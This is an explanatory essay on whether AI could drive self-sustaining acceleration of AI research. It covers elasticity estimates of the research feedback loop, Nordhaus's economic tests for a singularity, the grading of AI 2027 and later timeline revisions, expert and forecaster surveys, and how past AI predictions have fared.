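A doubling could be a single boost from better tools or the first step of an explosion. To distinguish the two, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether progress could keep accelerating with no growth in chips or human researchers. They call this self-sustaining acceleration and avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" because people use it in too many ways. Full automation of research is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

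Their loop has three links. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent. Multiplying the three gives the strength of the whole loop, and progress accelerates by itself if the product is above 1:

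return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

Cunningham and his co-authors put the return to research, the r of the simpler growth model, at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown about 3x a year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and estimate, from how scores rise with training compute, that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With r at 1, the loop sustains itself if those 4.5 points double research effort, which requires each point to raise research effort by roughly 15 percent.

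One estimate of AI's effect on research compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. It assumes that the older model gave researchers no speedup and uses the 4x figure from Anthropic's survey for recent models. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. At that rate, research effort rises by only about 48 percent when efficiency doubles, so each round of improvement is weaker than the last. To reach the threshold, where research effort doubles too, AI would have had to make research almost 12 times as productive over the same 16 points.

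Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation, and its result depends heavily on the assumed speed of algorithmic progress. The next table repeats the calculation with other estimates of that speed, keeping growth in research inputs at 3x a year.

| Growth in efficiency, per year | Return to research | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57x (Patel and Han, small models) | 0.41 | 37% |
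| 2.5x (Gundlach and colleagues, frontier scale) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3x (Cunningham and colleagues) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10x (Anson Ho's best guess) | 2.1 | 7% |

If Ho is right, the 9 percent is already above the threshold. But that figure is likely too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the survey answer of 4x is very probably an overestimate, and speeding up people's work increases total research effort by less, since experiments also need chips. With a 2x speedup, the top of the range in METR's survey, the gain is about 4 percent per point, which is below every row of the table.

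A recent rise may also not show up in the average over 16 points. GPT-5 helped AI researchers far more than GPT-2 did, so the effect per point has grown. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute spent on coding agents had increased 100-fold in six months, a sign that its researchers find them much more valuable than before. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is getting stronger but is not yet self-sustaining, and they don't rule out its becoming self-sustaining in the near future.

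Crossing it need not lead to an explosion, because the links can weaken again. AI may speed up only some of the algorithms that go into training. If half of the cost of training comes from steps that AI can't improve, eliminating the other half only doubles efficiency. Some improvements are also limited because a program that already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. For these reasons, Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which one component improves quickly until another holds it back. They add that if better algorithms help mainly in larger training runs, as the transformer did, even brilliant automated researchers would have to wait for more chips.

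More chips could come from a slower, economic loop, in which revenue from capable AI pays for computing power and data. AI companies' revenue has grown about 3x a year, but most of the money they spend still comes from investors. Local opposition can also slow this loop, and led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Better data from AI companies would narrow these estimates more than better theory would. Cunningham and colleagues ask the companies to publish how fast their algorithms have improved since 2024, how they divide research spending between staff and chips, and what share of technical advances AI produces. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, similarly finds existing evidence insufficient for forecasting automated AI research. It says outsiders depend on "patchy, voluntary releases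 of information from companies".

On 28 September more than 20 researchers published a paper on the possibility of an intelligence explosion. They included Geoffrey Hinton, the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Some tentative extrapolations in the paper suggest that AI could automate research projects lasting months by the middle of 2028. If METR's trend continues, time horizons would reach three months of work in late 2027. The paper matters partly because researchers at competing companies signed it along with academics who have long warned about AI. But agreement among experts doesn't measure how much AI is speeding up its own development, and an AI that can finish a three-month project might still not choose good projects.

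### The economy as a whole

AI research could accelerate without much effect on the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that most jobs need. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. It would probably affect software, mathematics and other work that a program can check, while messier work would change slowly.

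The economist William Nordhaus proposed ways to detect the broader kind in a 2021 paper on whether the economy was approaching a singularity. In his model, computers and software get cheaper quickly. If they can replace labour well, machines do a growing share of production and growth keeps accelerating. Otherwise, a shortage of other inputs soon limits what cheap computing can add, and growth stays ordinary. Whitfill and Wu asked the same question about substitution between researchers and chips.

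The second case should show up in national statistics long before growth becomes explosive. Productivity growth should speed up, the share of national income going to capital rather than wages should rise, and firms should accumulate capital, especially information technology, faster than output grows. Nordhaus checked these signs mainly against American data. A few were consistent with an approaching singularity, such as capital's rising share of income, but most were not, and he concluded that a singularity was not near. His data predate ChatGPT, so they are little evidence about today's AI, but the tests remain useful because they don't depend on benchmarks or on what AI companies choose to publish.

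The best recent evidence from firms shows little effect so far. Ivan Yotzov and colleagues surveyed more than 5,000 executives for a 2026 study. About 70 percent of their firms used AI, yet nine in ten reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, or a little under half a percentage point a year. American labour productivity has grown about 2 percent a year since the Second World War, so this would speed up growth by perhaps a quarter. That gain is tiny compared with the 9 percent annual growth in the scenario that Clark took to the IMF.

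Executives may be wrong about the future, and they are not well placed to notice small changes. A firm also gets little from a tool that most of its staff use for an hour or two a week. Anthropic (2026) measures how complex people's requests to Claude are, how much freedom they give it and how often it succeeds, but these measures don't show whether firms produce more as a result.

A better reason for caution is that earlier technologies were slow to raise productivity. Power stations began selling electricity in the early 1880s, but American factories saw large productivity gains only in the 1920s. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor. The gains came after they put a small motor on each machine and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that he could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics,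 and American productivity growth picked up about eight years later. Firms that adopt a new technology also spend heavily on training and reorganisation at first, which can lower measured productivity before it rises.

Official statistics miss some benefits as well. In experiments by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, people wanted far more money to give up AI chatbots than companies earn from them. Most of that value is not counted in GDP. Data-centre construction, by contrast, counts towards GDP immediately, whether or not the AI it supports turns out to be useful.

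Weak productivity figures in 2026 are therefore poor evidence against a loop that has only begun to speed up research at a few companies. They count against the claim, implied by some of the year's announcements, that a singularity has already arrived in the wider economy. One strong year would not establish that claim. American productivity growth rose for about a decade from the mid-1990s, largely because of computers, and then fell back. Nordhaus's tests require growth that keeps accelerating, and it would take several years of data to distinguish that from a similar boom.

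## Dated predictions and how they have fared

People have been putting dates on human-level AI and the singularity for sixty years, and some of those dates have passed.

| Forecaster | Year | Prediction | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. J. Good | 1965 | More likely than not, an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century | Missed |
| Hans Moravec | 1988 | Human-level AI by about 2010 | Missed, although supercomputers reached the speed he specified |
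| Vernor Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Open |
| Hans Moravec | 1998 | Human-level AI by 2040, far beyond human by 2050 | Open |
| Ray Kurzweil | 2005 | Human-level AI by 2029, singularity by 2045 | Open |

Good and Moravec were too optimistic, and Moravec then postponed his date by 30 years. Kurzweil repeated his dates in 2024. When Nick Bostrom and Vincent Müller polled AI researchers in 2012 and 2013, the median respondent gave human-level AI a 50 percent chance by 2040 to 2050, so Kurzweil's date was more than a decade earlier than the typical expert's. Many forecasters have since moved their dates closer to his. But even if human-level AI arrives in 2029, it won't confirm his date for the singularity, which depends on his trends continuing for another 16 years.

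### AI 2027 and its grades

The best-known recent prediction is AI 2027, a scenario that gives dates for Good's intelligence explosion. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group founded by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in April 2025. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its programming early in 2027. Its AI systems then take over AI research and reach superintelligence by the end of the year.

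Kokotajlo had a good record. In 2021 he wrote a year-by-year account of AI up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that a reader who missed the date could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". (Scott Alexander, who writes that blog, also helped to write AI 2027.)

The AI 2027 scenario was faster than its authors' median forecasts when they published it. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author, says its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. He also says that adding detail makes a story less likely to come true. If a story contains ten independent details, each 80 percent likely, the chance that all are right is about 11 percent.

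AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) grades the AI 2027 scenario mainly by pace, where 100 percent means that events are on schedule. In early 2026, it put progress in 2025 at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace.

| Measure | AI 2027 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 85% (from 72%) | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
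| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The 65 percent figure depends on how the authors combine the results. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75 percent, but seven of the 15 are about computing power, so the authors preferred to average by category. The category for how much AI speeds up research scored only 17 percent. In a reply at Second Thoughts, one of the graders attributed this low score mostly to a change of mind about how much AI was already helping in early 2025.

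In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the pace of progress to between 70 and 90 percent of the pace in AI 2027. At 75 percent, the 21 months between the scenario's publication and the start of 2027 become 28, and automated coding arrives in August 2027 if the rest of the scenario slows down in proportion. But AI 2027's most important prediction is that progress will accelerate once AI does the research, and accurate predictions about the years before then can't confirm it.

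### Three ways to date an automated coder

The project's main milestone is the automated coder. It arrives when the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimate when this will happen in three ways.

Forecasters can extrapolate METR's time horizons. In April, Kokotajlo guessed that an automated coder would need an 80 percent horizon of one year, down from his earlier guess of three years. Going from Claude Mythos Preview's four hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes nine doublings. At four months each, that is three years, which gives early 2029. The date is sooner if the doubling time keeps shrinking, but forecasters disagree strongly about whether it will.

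They can also use revenue to estimate when a company will first automate coding. The leading AI company's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index. They guess what revenue a company would have when it first automated coding, then calculate when the index would reach the matching level. This is indirect, since revenue also depends on how much computing power a company sets aside for customers.

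Their preferred method uses the speed-up that AI gives to programmers. A speed-up of 1x means no help at all, so they subtract 1 and assume that the remainder grows exponentially:

months to go = doubling time × log₂((speed-up needed − 1)/(speed-up now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a speed-up of 2x in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and a required speed-up of 20x. The speed-up minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. The table shows how the date of reaching the required speed-up changes with other estimates the authors discuss.

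| Speed-up in August 2026 | Doubling time | Months to 20x | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04x (Kokotajlo's rough lower bound) | 5 months | 44 | April 2030 |
| 2x | 5 months | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| 4x (Anthropic's staff survey) | 3.5 months | 9 | May 2027 |

The three-year spread comes entirely from uncertainty about how much AI helps programmers now and how quickly that help is growing. Estimates of both rely heavily on surveys of Anthropic's staff. A reader also pointed out that even a huge speed-up for human programmers doesn't show that AI can work without them.

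The three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs for each method. The authors say they tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, but accept that they may have favoured numbers that confirmed their views.

All these forecasts are conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible. The project made this clear only in August 2026, and admitted it had been vague before. The condition may well fail. Amodei called for a voluntary slowdown in 2026, and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. If companies slow down, an automated coder arriving later than predicted would not show that the forecast was wrong.

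Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts got later over 2025, then earlier in 2026. In April, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. They cited faster growth in time horizons and the sudden popularity of coding agents. The August update moved the dates slightly earlier again.

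### The revision of November 2026

The largest change came on 10 November, five days after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the pace of progress had doubled and that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use these estimates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI was speeding up overall progress by 1.7x. Three months earlier, under even their most aggressive model, the chance of this happening by November had been less than 4 percent.

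They also conclude that the acceleration is five months ahead of AI 2027. METR's 1.7x is lower than the 1.9x speed-up the scenario had by the end of 2026, but it covers all progress, including the part that comes from more computing power, while the scenario's figure covers only software research. The software part must therefore have sped up by more than 1.7x.

All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. They define this roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI. Lifland's median had been about 2030. The authors also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

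Their simpler extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. They then ran their full model and kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7x in November. The median date for a superhuman researcher in those futures was February 2027, three months after they published. That median moved later when they also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2x in May.

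If something happens that a model gave less than a 4 percent chance, either events are moving unusually fast or the measurement is wrong. At the low end of METR's range, 1.3x, AI's contribution would be about 1.2x, which is within the 1.15x to 1.3x that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected for 2026, according to thezvi. METR also writes that much of the evidence Anthropic removed from the report had several plausible interpretations. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. Most of the new extrapolations depend on data from Anthropic, so their agreement isn't conclusive.

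Naam also finds that AI 2027 overestimates the length of the real research tasks that AI can do by a factor of more than 100. Closing that gap would take about seven doublings, or a little over two years at four months per doubling. It would take longer if AI improves more slowly on real tasks than on benchmarks, as he thinks it does.

thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at under 50 percent, though not far under. He thinks many forecasters were belatedly accepting what AI companies had been telling them for months. This seems a more reasonable response than moving a median by three years because of one report with such a wide margin of error.

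### What the surveys ask

Surveys of larger groups mostly give later dates, but they ask about different things.

The research group AI Impacts asks researchers who have published at leading AI conferences when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In its December 2024 survey, the combined forecast was a 50 percent chance of this by 2042.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of AI experts and superforecasters in April and May 2026. Superforecasters are people with excellent records on short-term questions, mostly about world events. The survey used a demanding definition of AGI: a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date was 2050 for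 experts and 2047 for superforecasters. News reports that give only "2050" leave out this condition. A forecaster who gives an 80 percent chance overall, and thinks half of that chance falls before 2050, is giving a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050.

Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, has separate questions about weaker and stronger AI systems. The weaker system has to pass a short list of tests, including a school exam and an old video game. The stronger system also has to pass a long conversation test with expert judges and assemble a model car.

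| Forecast | Made | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | July 2026 | One system passes a few specific tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, general AI | July 2026 | One system passes harder tests, including a robotic one | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AI outdoes top professionals in all mainly non-physical jobs | 2047, if before 2100 |
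| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

Definitions explain part of the spread. The two Metaculus dates come from largely the same community and are four years apart because one list of tests is harder. The gap was much larger in a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, which asked some researchers when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could fully automate every occupation. The dates for a 50 percent chance were 2047 for the first question and 2116 for the second. The two outcomes are so similar that wording alone seems to have moved the answer by almost 70 years.

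But different definitions don't fully explain why the forecasts differ. The AI Impacts definition covers physical work, which makes it harder to meet than the Forecasting Research Institute's, yet the AI Impacts forecast is earlier. Forecasts also depend on who is asked. At about the same time as the 2024 AI Impacts survey, the website AI Digest used the same definition in a survey of 421 people, recruited mainly through social media and a newsletter. Half of them expected such machines by 2030, 12 years earlier than the conference researchers.

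The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, asked about the method instead of the date. In a 2025 report by its panel on the future of AI research, 76 percent of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. This fits the exhaustion version of the sceptical argument, but AGI could still arrive early if researchers add new methods. It is also unclear whether respondents counted reasoning models, which were only a few months old, as a current approach.

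Almost none of these surveys includes a question about a singularity. The main exception is a survey, released in 2017, of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Respondents judged whether it was broadly correct to expect a feedback loop in which AI does nearly all research and, within five years, makes technological progress more than ten times faster. Half doubted the argument (24 percent called it unlikely and 26 percent quite unlikely), 21 percent rated its chances about even, and 29 percent thought it was probably right (17 percent likely and 12 percent quite likely). They gave these answers years before language models could write useful code.

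### Who was too slow and who was too fast

Superforecasters and experts have repeatedly underestimated progress on benchmarks. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. On three other benchmarks, superforecasters gave the results that AI later achieved a 7 to 20 percent chance, and experts gave them 21 to 44 percent.

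Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the AI Digest group's forecasts with what happened by the end of 2025. People who already expected fast progress did better.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (1 matches human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 62% | 82% |
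| OSWorld, using a computer | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath, mathematics | 40% | 41% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The group was close on most benchmarks, underestimated revenue by almost half and overestimated public concern. Some of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure. But even with the right figure, 3x growth, the top of the range many respondents used, would have given only $19 billion.

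Careful forecasters who follow the field closely have also underestimated the pace of progress. After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that AI was unlikely to do month-long tasks with 80 percent reliability by the start of 2028. Mythos Preview reached four hours in March 2026. If task length keeps doubling every four months, in line with the benchmark trend, it would reach a working month in about December 2027, which is roughly the outcome he thought unlikely.

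Enthusiasts have made the opposite mistake. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions and counted four as misses:

- Geoffrey Hinton expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021.
- Amodei expected AI to write 90 percent of code by late 2025.
- Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
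- Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.

The one hit was the Olympiad gold medal. The site picks the loudest predictions, so their 20 percent success rate is weak evidence of how accurate enthusiasts are in general. The annual State of AI Report, which grades its own one-year forecasts, has a better record. Of its 69 forecasts, 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses.

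Some of the enthusiasts' predictions missed only narrowly. Amodei's prediction about code had nearly come true at his own company by May 2026. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts also underestimated it, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. He suggests that when a company leader promises something in six months, people should expect it in six to 18 months. Hinton's forecast about a whole profession would still have failed under that rule, because it was wrong even five years after its date.

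### From benchmark scores to longer-range claims

Accurate benchmark predictions show that a forecaster understands how quickly scores rise, but they are much weaker evidence that the forecaster is right about AGI. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to outdo human workers by 2030 predicted benchmarks about as well as those who expected this later. Lifland disagrees with Ege Erdil, who expects AGI to take decades, mainly about what the scores mean for real work.

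Suppose a benchmark result occurs that forecasters who expect AGI soon had given a 30 percent chance, and those who expect AGI much later had given 25 percent. Someone who thought both groups equally likely to be right should then favour the first by about 55 to 45. Many such results would together be strong evidence only if they were independent, but benchmark scores tend to rise together.

Skill on one kind of question may also not carry over to another. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier on conditional questions, such as what would follow if one side won, the systems did significantly worse. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion are also conditional, and there is no similar past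 event to learn from.

Forecasters also tend to be too sure of themselves. In *AI forecasting retrospective*, Carlini (2025) asked readers to answer 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030 by giving ranges they were 90 percent confident in. It was too early to grade the answers, but when two people's ranges don't overlap, at least one must be wrong, and he concluded from the spread of answers that most readers were probably overconfident.

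The end of 2027 will provide a more direct test. In *AI 2027*, machines do AI research better than people by then, while *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a sceptical reply, predicts that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving". METR's findings already count somewhat against the sceptical prediction, depending on what "meaningfully" means, and an AI that did AI research better than people by then would refute it outright.
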